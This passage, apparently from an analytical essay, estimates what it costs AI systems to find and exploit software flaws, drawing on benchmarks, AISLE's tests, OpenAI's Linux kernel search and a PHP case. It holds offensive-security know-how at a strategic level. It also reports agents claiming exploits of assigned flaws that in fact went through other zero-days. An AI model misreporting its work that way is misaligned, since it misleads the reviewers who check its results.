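The patched-function column shows that Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in every run after it had been fixed, so their success on the flawed version isn't evidence that they can tell the two apart. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run on both versions. The patched function is an unusually hard test because it differs from the flawed one by a single check. The same models would presumably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.

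Fort concluded from these results that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Critics objected that AISLE had done the hard part itself. A commenter quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contrasted sifting through a million lines of code with being handed three lines that contain a bug. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection and adds that the models received hints about what to look for.

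In terms of the formula, AISLE set N and k to 1 by selecting the code, so its test measured only d. In the invented example, N and k account for the whole difference between $0.63 for the challenge and $250 for the large program. Fort concedes much of this objection and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

His reply is that selecting code doesn't take much intelligence, because software can feed a model every piece of a program. The price of small models makes this plausible. At $0.11 per million tokens, reading a slice the size of Heelan's smaller one costs about a third of a cent, not counting what the model writes. Reading 20,000 such slices costs about $60. A weak model can even be cheaper overall. If it detects a flaw only 10% of the time, finding the first flaw in the large program costs about $120, compared with $250 for a model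 that detects a flaw 80% of the time but costs $0.05 per reading.

AISLE then built a scanner of this kind. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes it as a single Python file with no agent loop, which AISLE ran on the full FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. Fort says that cheap models found real flaws this way without anyone selecting the code for them, and that the scanner detected the flaw Anthropic had showcased. In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who blogs as clearbluejar puts the cost of AISLE's own reproduction at under $100. clearbluejar tried to repeat the FreeBSD result with two open models on about 50 files. Both models seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but a further run cast doubt on that.

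Some evidence from outside AISLE supports the view that a good search procedure can make up for a weaker model. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a workflow in which one agent keeps a journal of the search and decides which specialised agent to use next. The workflow's designer reports finding zero-days in widely used software with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GLM 5.1, which anyone can download.

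So the critics are right about the first experiment, and Fort seems to be right that reading a whole kernel is affordable. It is still disputed whether anyone can afford to check the output, and how many flaws have a d of zero for a cheap model. The published tests are too small to settle the second question. When the security company Vidoc also tried the OpenBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. If GPT-5.4 also had three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 60%.

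### What the OpenBSD find cost

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws without knowing where they were, and gives the cost of finding one this way. The model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets data from the internet gets a 5. Separate agents then start on different files, beginning with the highest ratings. Each can read the code, run the program and test for suspected flaws, and it either reports a flaw or states that it found none. A last agent filters out findings that are real but unimportant.

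About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. They produced the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but $50 understates the cost of finding it because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The search cost a few hundred dollars per finding, or $20,000 if the whole cost is assigned to the most serious one. Both figures are legitimate because k depends on what the searcher wants. OpenBSD's maintainers may want to fix every finding, but most may be worthless to an attacker who needs to crash machines remotely, in which case k is close to 1.

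The bill is also ten times that of the most expensive example in the table. Much of the difference comes from a higher c. A run cost up to $20 on average, because an agent that experiments with a program does far more than read one unit of code. Experimenting presumably raises d as well, but the published totals are not enough to calculate by how much.

The $20,000 spent on the OpenBSD search is a poor guide to what the next search would cost. One success in a thousand runs is compatible with a true rate between 1 in 180 and 1 in 40,000, so the expected cost of finding a similar flaw could be anywhere from $4,000 to $800,000. Anthropic also chose which results to showcase after seeing them, which tends to make the cost look low. A second search is some evidence that the OpenBSD result was not a fluke. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world,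 cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws, including one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years.

These sums are small for a government or a large company, but large compared with the cost of solving a challenge. They don't include the cost of turning a flaw into an exploit.

### Why later finds cost more

In the formula, each flaw takes more searching to find than the last only because fewer remain. Real flaws also differ in how hard they are to notice, and searchers find the easy ones first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this effect for fuzzers. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total, and calculated how the results would change if each fuzzer produced inputs faster, as it would with more machines.

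A fuzzer running on twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time. On a set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding additional flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines, and the number might have to double for every new flaw.

The explanation lies in how rarely inputs trigger each flaw. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability p_i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is the sum, over all flaws, of

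1 − (1 − p_i)^n.

A program might have five flaws, where one input in a thousand triggers the first, one in ten thousand the second, and so on down to one in ten million for the fifth. A fuzzer would find 2.7 of them on average after 100,000 inputs, 3.7 after a million and 4.6 after ten million. Each additional flaw takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before, but finding the first two again soon becomes trivial.

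Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was running its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines have stopped finding anything, so Google runs a hundred times as many for a month and finds five new critical flaws. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more in a month. This protects Google well against anyone who searches in the same way.

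Benchmarks of known flaws could be misleading for a similar reason. CyberGym's flaws were all found by fuzzing, so the benchmark leaves out the flaws that fuzzers rarely find. If language-model agents behave like fuzzers, extra computing power will quickly raise their scores on known flaws but only slowly increase the number of new flaws they find. Evaluators could test this by plotting the number of different flaws found against the number of runs, with the runs on a logarithmic scale. A straight line would mean that the fuzzing result also holds for agents.

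However, this result holds only when the fuzzer stays the same. A searcher who works differently has a different p for each flaw, and may easily find flaws that a fuzzer would almost never hit. For example, triggering the old FFmpeg flaw takes a video frame with 65,536 separate parts, while real video uses a handful. Some evidence suggests that AI systems also differ in which flaws they find easily. AISLE says it found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. It also claims six CVE entries from August 2026 in curl, a program for transferring data, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reported none. These are a vendor's accounts of its own successes, but they are what one would expect if each system missed different flaws.

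A new kind of searcher therefore starts with a supply of flaws that it can find easily, even in software that others have searched for decades. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that this keeps happening, as each better tool exposes another layer of harder flaws. If so, the low cost per finding in Mythos Preview's first weeks may partly reflect a backlog of such flaws, and the thousandth flaw in a program may cost more to find than the tenth did.

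### Planted flaws in 54 million lines

The share of flaws a system finds is hard to estimate from searches like Anthropic's, because nobody knows k. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) by planting flaws in real open-source projects. As in a capture-the-flag contest, there was certain to be something to find, but the systems had to search for it in code of realistic size. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the competition, calls it the largest so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws.

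DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) compares the results of the final with those of the semifinal a year earlier.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found besides | 1 | 18 |

Some reports give 77% as the share of planted flaws found in the final, because DARPA first counted 70 and later corrected the number to 63. DARPA also describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams patched, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that teams found.

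The final covered 54 million lines of code, with an average of one planted flaw per 860,000 lines. Teams spent an average of about $152 per task. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, says its system scored on repositories of more than five million lines. This is the best evidence that a program's size alone doesn't prevent automated search from finding its flaws, and it predates Mythos Preview by eight months.

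The 86%, however, counts every flaw that at least one of seven systems found, so a single system may have found considerably fewer. The systems also used tools other than language models, and according to FuzzingBrain most of its competitors relied heavily on ordinary fuzzing. Some tasks also didn't involve searching a whole program. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* distinguishes full scans from delta scans, in which a system received a code base and a specific set of changes to it. A system that can concentrate on those changes has a much smaller N than the line count suggests.

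Planted flaws may also be easier to notice than real ones. An old flaw still present in a popular library was missed by every earlier search, so it is probably hard to find. A flaw that an organiser wrote for the competition hasn't been selected in this way. It is more like a mistake that a programmer made last week, so 86% is better evidence about catching new mistakes than about finding flaws that decades of review have missed.

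Earlier searchers had not yet caught the 18 real flaws, though one project's maintainers found and patched one of them in parallel. Twelve were in Java projects and six in C projects. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found only one real flaw in the semifinal, in the database library SQLite3. The increase is encouraging for the systems' builders, but the count can't be converted into a success rate because nobody knows how many other real flaws those 54 million lines contain.

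## Whether finding the flaw is the limiting step

After finding code that looks flawed, an attacker still has to trigger the flaw in the running program and then build an exploit. Any of these steps could limit an AI system. Capture-the-flag challenges leave out most of the searching but usually include the exploit, so how well a high score predicts success against production software depends partly on which step is the limiting one.

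### Three probabilities

For a given flaw, the chance that a system gets all the way to an exploit is

P(find) × P(trigger given find) × P(exploit given trigger).

The limiting step is the one whose improvement would raise the overall success rate most. Suppose a system finds a flaw 20% of the time, triggers 80% of the flaws it finds and exploits half of those it triggers, so it succeeds 8% of the time. Adding ten percentage points to the finding rate would raise overall success to 12%, compared with 9.6% for the same increase in exploiting and 9% for triggering. A fixed improvement always helps most at the step with the lowest probability, because the gain is multiplied by the other two probabilities.

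In practice the steps affect one another. A better searcher finds flaws that earlier searchers missed, and these may also be harder to trigger. If so, P(trigger given find) falls as P(find) rises, and the product increases by less than the formula suggests.

The formula also describes a single flaw, but any flaw may be enough for an attacker. If a program has k flaws and the system has an independent chance q of exploiting each, its chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With 20 flaws and q at 8%, that is 81%. So finding flaws can be the limiting step for a maintainer who wants to fix them all, but not for an attacker who wants to break in.

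### CyberGym-E2E

Most of the evidence that finding the flaw is the limiting step comes from *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the successor to CyberGym. It uses 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects, again taken from the records of OSS-Fuzz. The median project has 613,227 lines of code in 1,811 files. An agent receives the code and the tools to build it, but no description of the flaw. It has to find a flaw, write a file that crashes the program, and write a patch. In the main experiment, each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and $10.

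The scoring has four stages, and an agent must pass each to reach the next. First, the agent must produce a file that crashes the program. Its patch must then stop that crash, and the patched version must pass the project's own tests. Finally, the patch must also stop the crash that OSS-Fuzz recorded, which shows that the agent fixed the flaw on the benchmark's list and not a different one. In a patch-only setting, the agent starts with the recorded crash and only has to write the patch.

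Shi and colleagues ran the older models on the first 615 tasks and the newer ones on all 920. All the figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Patched when given the crash | Crashed the program from code alone | Also patched it and passed the tests | Also fixed the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 5.0 |
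| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost cap | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 22.2 |

Shi and colleagues concluded from the gap between 82.3% and 19.2% for Opus 4.5 that discovery, rather than patching, is the main bottleneck. They are right that discovery limits the models more than patching does. After producing its own crash, Opus 4.5 created a working patch 77% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 97% of the time. Perfect patching would have raised GPT-5.4's score only from 65.9% to 67.9%.

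Attackers don't need to patch anything, and patching is a different skill from exploiting. The high patching scores therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to exploit a flaw once it has triggered it, and CyberGym-E2E has no stage that measures this.

The 24.9% combines finding flaws with triggering them, so it doesn't measure discovery alone either. An agent that locates a flaw but can't write a file that triggers it fails just like an agent that finds nothing. Opus 4.5 could have got this score by finding every flaw and triggering about a quarter of them, or by finding only the ones it triggered.

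To separate the two, evaluators could run the same tasks a third way, telling the agent where the flaw is but withholding the crash. The closest existing figures come from CyberGym's Level 1, which gives the agent a description of the flaw. Opus 4.6 scored 67% there, according to the transcription of Anthropic's results. On CyberGym-E2E, where it had only the code, it crashed the program in 39.7% of tasks with the $10 cap and 66.3% without the cap. Taken at face value, these figures show that Opus 4.6 did about as well without a description as with one when its spending wasn't capped.

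That comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks only partly overlap and are scored differently. CyberGym counts a crash only if the official patch removes it, while any crash passes the first stage of CyberGym-E2E. Even without the cap, Opus 4.6 fixed the listed flaw in only 26.2% of the tasks. So finding the flaw seems to have limited Opus 4.6 a good deal if it had to find a particular one, and much less if any flaw would do.

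GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern. In about two-thirds of its successes, it fixed a flaw other than the listed one. Its 22.2% figure probably understates how often it could find the listed flaw, because the task asks for one flaw and an agent can stop once it finds any. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers ask agents for as many flaws as possible, which would give a better estimate of P(find) for each flaw.

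The cost cap accounts for some of the apparent difficulty. More than half of Opus 4.5's runs hit it, and removing it raised the model's end-to-end score from 19.2% to 34.1%. Without the cap, Opus 4.5 completed 13.9% of the tasks within 30 minutes, 23.2% within 60 and 34.1% within 90. Its gain in the last half hour was slightly larger than in the one before, which doesn't fit Shi and colleagues' description of diminishing returns to a larger budget.

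Simply repeating the attempt helps much less. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that fails a task usually fails it again because it repeats similar mistakes. When they gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed run and an explanation of what went wrong, its score rose from 34.1% to 41.2%.

The agent software also matters more for the first stage than for patching. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crashed the program in 18.1% of the tasks, compared with 9.3% with OpenHands. Its patch-only scores were proportionally much closer, at 77.4% and 68.9%. OpenHands tends to read whole files, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines, so OpenHands fills the model's limited working memory sooner. This suggests that locating the flaw was part of the difficulty, though an agent short of memory would also struggle to work out how to trigger it.

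As at CyberGym's Level 0, the agents knew there was a flaw to find. Their instructions also listed the kinds of memory error to look for and pointed them to the code through which the fuzzer feeds its inputs, so they could ignore any code those inputs don't reach. The benchmark therefore probably makes discovery look easier than it is.

Shi and colleagues also read 200 of Opus 4.5's runs. In some failures, the agent located the flawed code but couldn't trace the path from an input to it, which is a failure of triggering. They don't report how common this was. The typical successful run they describe begins with the agent taking keywords from a description of the flaw, but the end-to-end setting is supposed to withhold any description, so it is hard to know how far these observations apply to discovery.

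An internal OpenAI discovery test combines even more steps: a model earns points for finding serious flaws, demonstrating them and writing good reports. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model, scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and attributes the difference to shorter, less detailed reports. If that is correct, the lower score had little to do with finding flaws.

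### Noticing a flaw in the right file

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from AISLE, isolates one part of discovery. It tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could rediscover 95 CVEs that AISLE's systems had found in eight open-source projects. Each model had access to the project as it stood before the fix and a list of files to examine, which had a median of 911 lines in total.

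The model had to report the flaw but not trigger it. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 terra, compared each report with the known flaw and gave credit only if the code, cause, attack conditions and impact all matched. The test therefore measures whether a model detects a flaw in the right file, which is the d in the formula for search cost.

Each model tried four times to find each flaw, and a flaw counted as found if at least one attempt succeeded. The results below come from runs in which a model first wrote a short briefing on the code.

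| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

Much of the internet relies on the C projects, which are OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server. The JavaScript and PHP projects are web applications. Differences in the kinds of flaw common in each group don't seem to explain the gap, since it also appears among the 37 flaws that involve logins and permissions. Within that set, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, 5.8 found each PHP flaw and 3.0 found each C flaw.

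Simecek and colleagues guess that in a web application, one file is usually enough to tell which data comes from an untrusted user. In the C projects, a flaw often depends on what many earlier function calls have done, so some of the evidence is outside the files the model is examining. Flaws were also harder to find in larger amounts of code, even among the C projects alone.

These results help estimate how many flaws a cheap model would never notice, which AISLE's earlier tests were too small to show. Ten of the 95 flaws were missed by all ten models in every pass, with and without the briefing. Most of the misses were in C. A searcher using these models would therefore miss some serious flaws in C infrastructure, however many times it scanned the right file, unless it changed its method. Combining models helps somewhat. One pass from each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average,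 while four passes from the best single model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65.

A small model working on large C code has a low chance of finding the flaw, P(find), even after someone has picked out the right file. Finding flaws is much less of an obstacle in JavaScript. HoF-Bench has no triggering stage, so it can't show whether triggering a flaw is even harder than finding it, and it doesn't include the strongest models.

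The figures could be too high or too low. AISLE chose the flaws from its own discoveries, which makes the benchmark too easy because it excludes any flaw that AISLE's systems can't detect. The models' training data may also have included information about these CVEs. But the strict matching gives no credit for a partly correct report, and each pass could return at most five reports.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

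The main evidence that finding the flaw is not the limiting step comes from a $1.2 million search that OpenAI ran in mid-October 2026 and describes in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Agents using an unreleased model searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Such flaws don't by themselves let an attacker in from the internet.

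One group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* counts 5,034 such targets, containing about 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the kernel. A second group read that code and reported possible flaws. A third tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine, and exploit-writing agents then attacked the most promising flaws on a standard desktop system with its usual protections on. The counts come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*.

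| Stage | Count | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported, within 12 hours | 2,308 | – |
| Flaws triggered, within 30 hours | 1,724 | 75% |
| Exploits that gave full control | 1,169 | 68% |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 | – |

OpenAI said its operational challenge was "not discovery, but determining which findings could be reproduced" and which were most serious. Its researchers had too many candidates to check by hand. The agents sorted them first, but people still reviewed every exploit and patch before OpenAI sent anything to the kernel's maintainers. The scan and this manual analysis together took ten days.

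Most of the candidates seem to have been real. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI attributed only 3% of the findings it couldn't reproduce to mistaken analysis. If the rest were real flaws, about a quarter of what the agents had found dropped out at the triggering stage. At least another third dropped out at the exploit stage, partly by design, because the agents tried only the most promising flaws.

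With these figures, perfect triggering would have raised the number of exploits by about a third, and perfect exploitation by about half. Calling either of them the limiting step would also require P(find), which can't be calculated from the run because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the kernel contained. If there were 1,200, discovery was nearly solved, but if there were 10,000, better discovery would have raised the total more than any other improvement. OpenAI's statement is about which step gave its staff the most work, not the step at which the most flaws were lost.

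An earlier run suggests that, at least until recently, such runs left many exploitable flaws unexploited. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits of the same type for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and produced 5.7 times as many. Most of the 948 flaws were presumably already in the kernel in July, so the July system could have exploited at most about 18% of them. It might have failed to find the others, or found them and failed to exploit them.

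Another way to estimate P(find) is to compare the flaws OpenAI's agents found with those other people found. By the end of the ten days, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Assuming that these groups don't overlap, others already knew about 403 of the flaws, or 43%. The missing number is how many exploitable flaws those people found that OpenAI's agents did not. If others had found 800 in all, for example, the agents would have found about half of them, giving a rough P(find) of one half. That estimate would probably be too high, because many of the other searchers use similar models and so tend to find the same flaws.

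OpenAI's agents found so many exploitable flaws partly because such flaws were common in the code they chose. It had about one for every 3,000 lines, compared with one planted flaw per 860,000 lines in the final of DARPA's competition. At that density, finding a first flaw takes little effort. This partly reflects the state of the kernel, and the same agents might have had far more trouble finding anything in better-maintained software.

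Because flaws are plentiful, a model can also do poorly on CyberGym-E2E and still find many in practice. Even a small chance of finding each flaw yields a long list when there are thousands to find. Opus 4.6 fixed the listed flaw in only 15.7% of the benchmark's tasks under the $10 cap. Yet in early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic pointed the same model at the kernel's source files one after another and got several hundred possible crashes that still had to be checked (AI Beat, 2026). His prompt presented the task as a capture-the-flag challenge. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him as saying that he had never before found a remotely exploitable flaw of this type in the kernel, and now had several.

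Organisations that run such searches on their own or other people's software describe the same backlog. The security company Trail of Bits spent a week in June 2026 searching 19 open-source projects with models that included GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls the output a "firehose" that maintainers have to sort into real flaws and plausible mistakes. Okta, which makes login software, scanned hundreds of repositories with two models and four different search procedures, accepting duplicates and more checking work in exchange for wider coverage (*Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, 2026). Both companies spend more staff time checking findings than producing them.

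OpenAI's counts also depend on correctly identifying which flaw each exploit uses. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits of their assigned flaws, but human reviewers found that 20 had taken control through a different zero-day. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but counting these cases overstates P(exploit given trigger) for the assigned flaws. OpenAI then tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

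All of these figures come from OpenAI, and TechRadar says the report reads like marketing for the unreleased model. The patches the maintainers have already made are outside evidence that at least some of the flaws are real, but they can't confirm the total.

### A PHP flaw known since 2024

PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, had a flaw that people knew about long before anyone could exploit it. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), either flaw could, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

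One of the flaws had first come up in 2024, during an outside security audit. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the Foundation's reasons for not fixing it then. Nobody knew how to use it to run code on a server. The possible fixes risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, the security team couldn't agree on one, and the few developers with the necessary knowledge had other work.

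In 2026 the Foundation asked for a new audit under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Researchers from the security company Calif began work with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, and one of them identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* states that another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that showing that the flaws were exploitable took a chain of steps near the limit of what human researchers could manage, and that AI models had made it much easier.

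The probability of finding that flaw, P(find), was effectively 1 from 2024, but an exploit was still missing. A test of discovery alone would have counted the 2024 audit as a success, although its result was of no practical use to an attacker. The fix was also delayed partly because people believed the flaw couldn't do much harm.

The Foundation's developers were short of time and mostly argued about how to repair the flaw, so the two years without an exploit don't show that serious attempts to write one had failed. Twelve days of concentrated work with a strong model were then enough to produce one. A skilled human team with the same assignment might also have succeeded, though perhaps more slowly.

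The flaw's earlier history fits the opposite account, in which discovery is the limiting step. According to Wiz, the underlying mistakes had been in PHP for decades, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had noticed them for most of that time. For people who read the 2024 audit, exploitation then became the limiting step. The case also drew attention because it ended in an emergency. Nobody has counted the known flaws that researchers have tried to exploit with AI and given up on, so this one success isn't enough to estimate P(exploit given trigger).

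### Targets, models and budgets

Much of the disagreement between CyberGym-E2E and OpenAI's search comes from their budgets. In the benchmark, an agent had $10 per project, and the median project had 613,227 lines. OpenAI spent about $240 on each of its 5,034 targets, which averaged fewer than 600 lines, although this also paid for triggering the flaws and writing exploits and patches. The benchmark's agents had to use some of their $10 to choose where to look, which a separate group of agents had already done in OpenAI's run.

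The claim that finding the flaw is the limiting step therefore fits best for small budgets and large C programs. It fits small models especially well, since they missed most C flaws in HoF-Bench even in the right file. It also fits the frontier models of late 2025, although CyberGym-E2E can't separate finding a flaw from triggering it. The claim became less true over the following months. The gap between patching a given crash and completing the whole task was 63 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and 21 points for GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 was tested on a larger set of tasks.

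Finding enough flaws to attack a system is no longer the obstacle for a strong model with a large budget, as in the Linux run. An attacker who wants one exploit could have stopped searching long before the 948th finding. A maintainer who wants to remove every flaw may still be limited by discovery, even with thousands of reports waiting to be read, because nobody knows what share of the flaws the search found.

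For web applications, an AI may be able to find a flaw on a small budget and turn it into an exploit with little extra work. The security company Searchlight Cyber asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search WordPress's source code for a way to gain full control of a site without a login. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that in just over ten hours, and for about $25, the model found a flaw and turned it into an exploit that did this. This agrees with the high detection rates for web applications in HoF-Bench. But this is one published success, and similar attempts that failed would be less likely to be reported.

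Exploitation is more likely to be the limiting step when someone already knows about a flaw but can't use it, as with PHP, or when the target has strong defences. OpenAI also ran its agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a hardened kernel with fewer parts exposed to attack. According to Help Net Security, the agents produced 21 exploits that gave full control and 25 demonstrations that only leaked information. Exploits had outnumbered leaks by four to one on the ordinary desktop system, so leaks made up a larger share of the results on the hardened kernel.

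Yet each exploit on the hardened kernel cost about $1,570, only a fifth more than the $1,280 per distinct flaw on the desktop system. The smaller search may have picked up only the easiest finds, in which case the next 21 would cost more. Even so, the hardening raised the cost less than one would expect if exploitation were by far the hardest step for this model.

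## Exploiting a flaw against the defences of deployed software

The researcher's picture file can crash the image library, but an attacker must also get past several defences to turn that crash into control of a phone.

Some defences protect memory. The operating system loads a program at a different address each time it starts (address space layout randomisation, or ASLR), so an attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it. A wrong guess usually crashes it. A compiler can also place a secret value, called a stack canary, beside data that a flaw might overwrite. If the value changes, the program stops.

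Other defences limit what an attacker gains. The phone may open pictures in a sandbox, a process that can't read messages or other files, so an attacker who controls it needs a second flaw to get out. Operating systems also separate ordinary accounts from the administrator's, and programs from the kernel. Configuration can also protect a phone, since a flaw in the code for a rare picture format is harmless if the phone's maker has switched that format off.

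Suppose an attacker can use 40% of such flaws to take control of the picture process, and then has a 10% chance of escaping the sandbox. The attacker would take over the phone 4% of the time, but a test that left out the sandbox would measure a 40% success rate.

Most of these defences address memory errors, so they don't protect the notebook website, which reveals the administrator's note while running exactly as its programmer wrote it. This may be one reason web applications, such as WordPress in the $25 example, can be so cheap to exploit.

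Challenge designers decide which protections are enabled and make sure there is a way past them. But in deployed software, the combined protections may make a flaw impossible to exploit.

### ExploitGym with protections off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real flaws, first with standard protections off and then with them on. The benchmark contains 898 flaws that maintainers have since patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, and many of those 520 flaws come from CyberGym. Another 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

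The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, but not the patch, so it doesn't have to find or reproduce the flaw itself. The target runs separately and holds a flag that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. An attempt succeeds if the agent submits the flag within two hours and an AI judge agrees that it used the flaw it was given.

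Each agent made one attempt per flaw with the protections off. Wang and colleagues then turned the protections on and re-ran each agent only on the tasks it had solved. The table gives successes before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
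| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

With the protections off, the best model exploited only 17.5% of the flaws. Turning the protections on eliminated about four in five of the successes across all models. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%, while the other four models kept none. Mythos Preview exploited about three times as many flaws as GPT-5.4 without protections and 15 times as many with them. A test without protections therefore overstates what every model could do to deployed software and makes the models look more alike than they are.

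The re-runs exaggerate the effect of the protections somewhat. An agent doesn't do the same thing every time, so some of the 157 successes would have failed on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. The 45 may also be an undercount, since a model that failed the first time by bad luck wasn't run again.

A more basic problem with the success rates is that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Fuzzers found many of them, and a fuzzer reports any crash, whether or not an attacker could use it. In V8, agents did better on flaws that people had reported than on those a fuzzer had found. Across all the runs, including some that lasted six hours, the agents together exploited 239 flaws, so at least 27% of the set is exploitable with the protections off. If those 239 were the only exploitable flaws, Mythos Preview's 157 would be a success rate of 66% instead of 17.5%. Its true success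 rate on exploitable flaws is somewhere between the two, and nobody knows how many of the flaws remain exploitable with the protections on.

Failures are hard to interpret without a confirmed exploit for every task, because a scorer can't always tell whether a model correctly judged a flaw unexploitable or just gave up. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable, and Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. A crash can also look more harmless than it is. GPT-5.4 received one V8 flaw whose proof of concept crashed only a debugging version of the engine and produced an ordinary error message in the normal version. It still built a working exploit, although the exploit failed once the protections were turned back on.

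The two-hour limit held back the strongest model most. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour.

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210 if flags that agents reached through some other flaw are included, a much smaller gap than 157 to 120. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel. All these scores are for models with the developers' usual safety filters off. OpenAI's default filters blocked every one of GPT-5.5's attempts when Wang and colleagues turned them back on.

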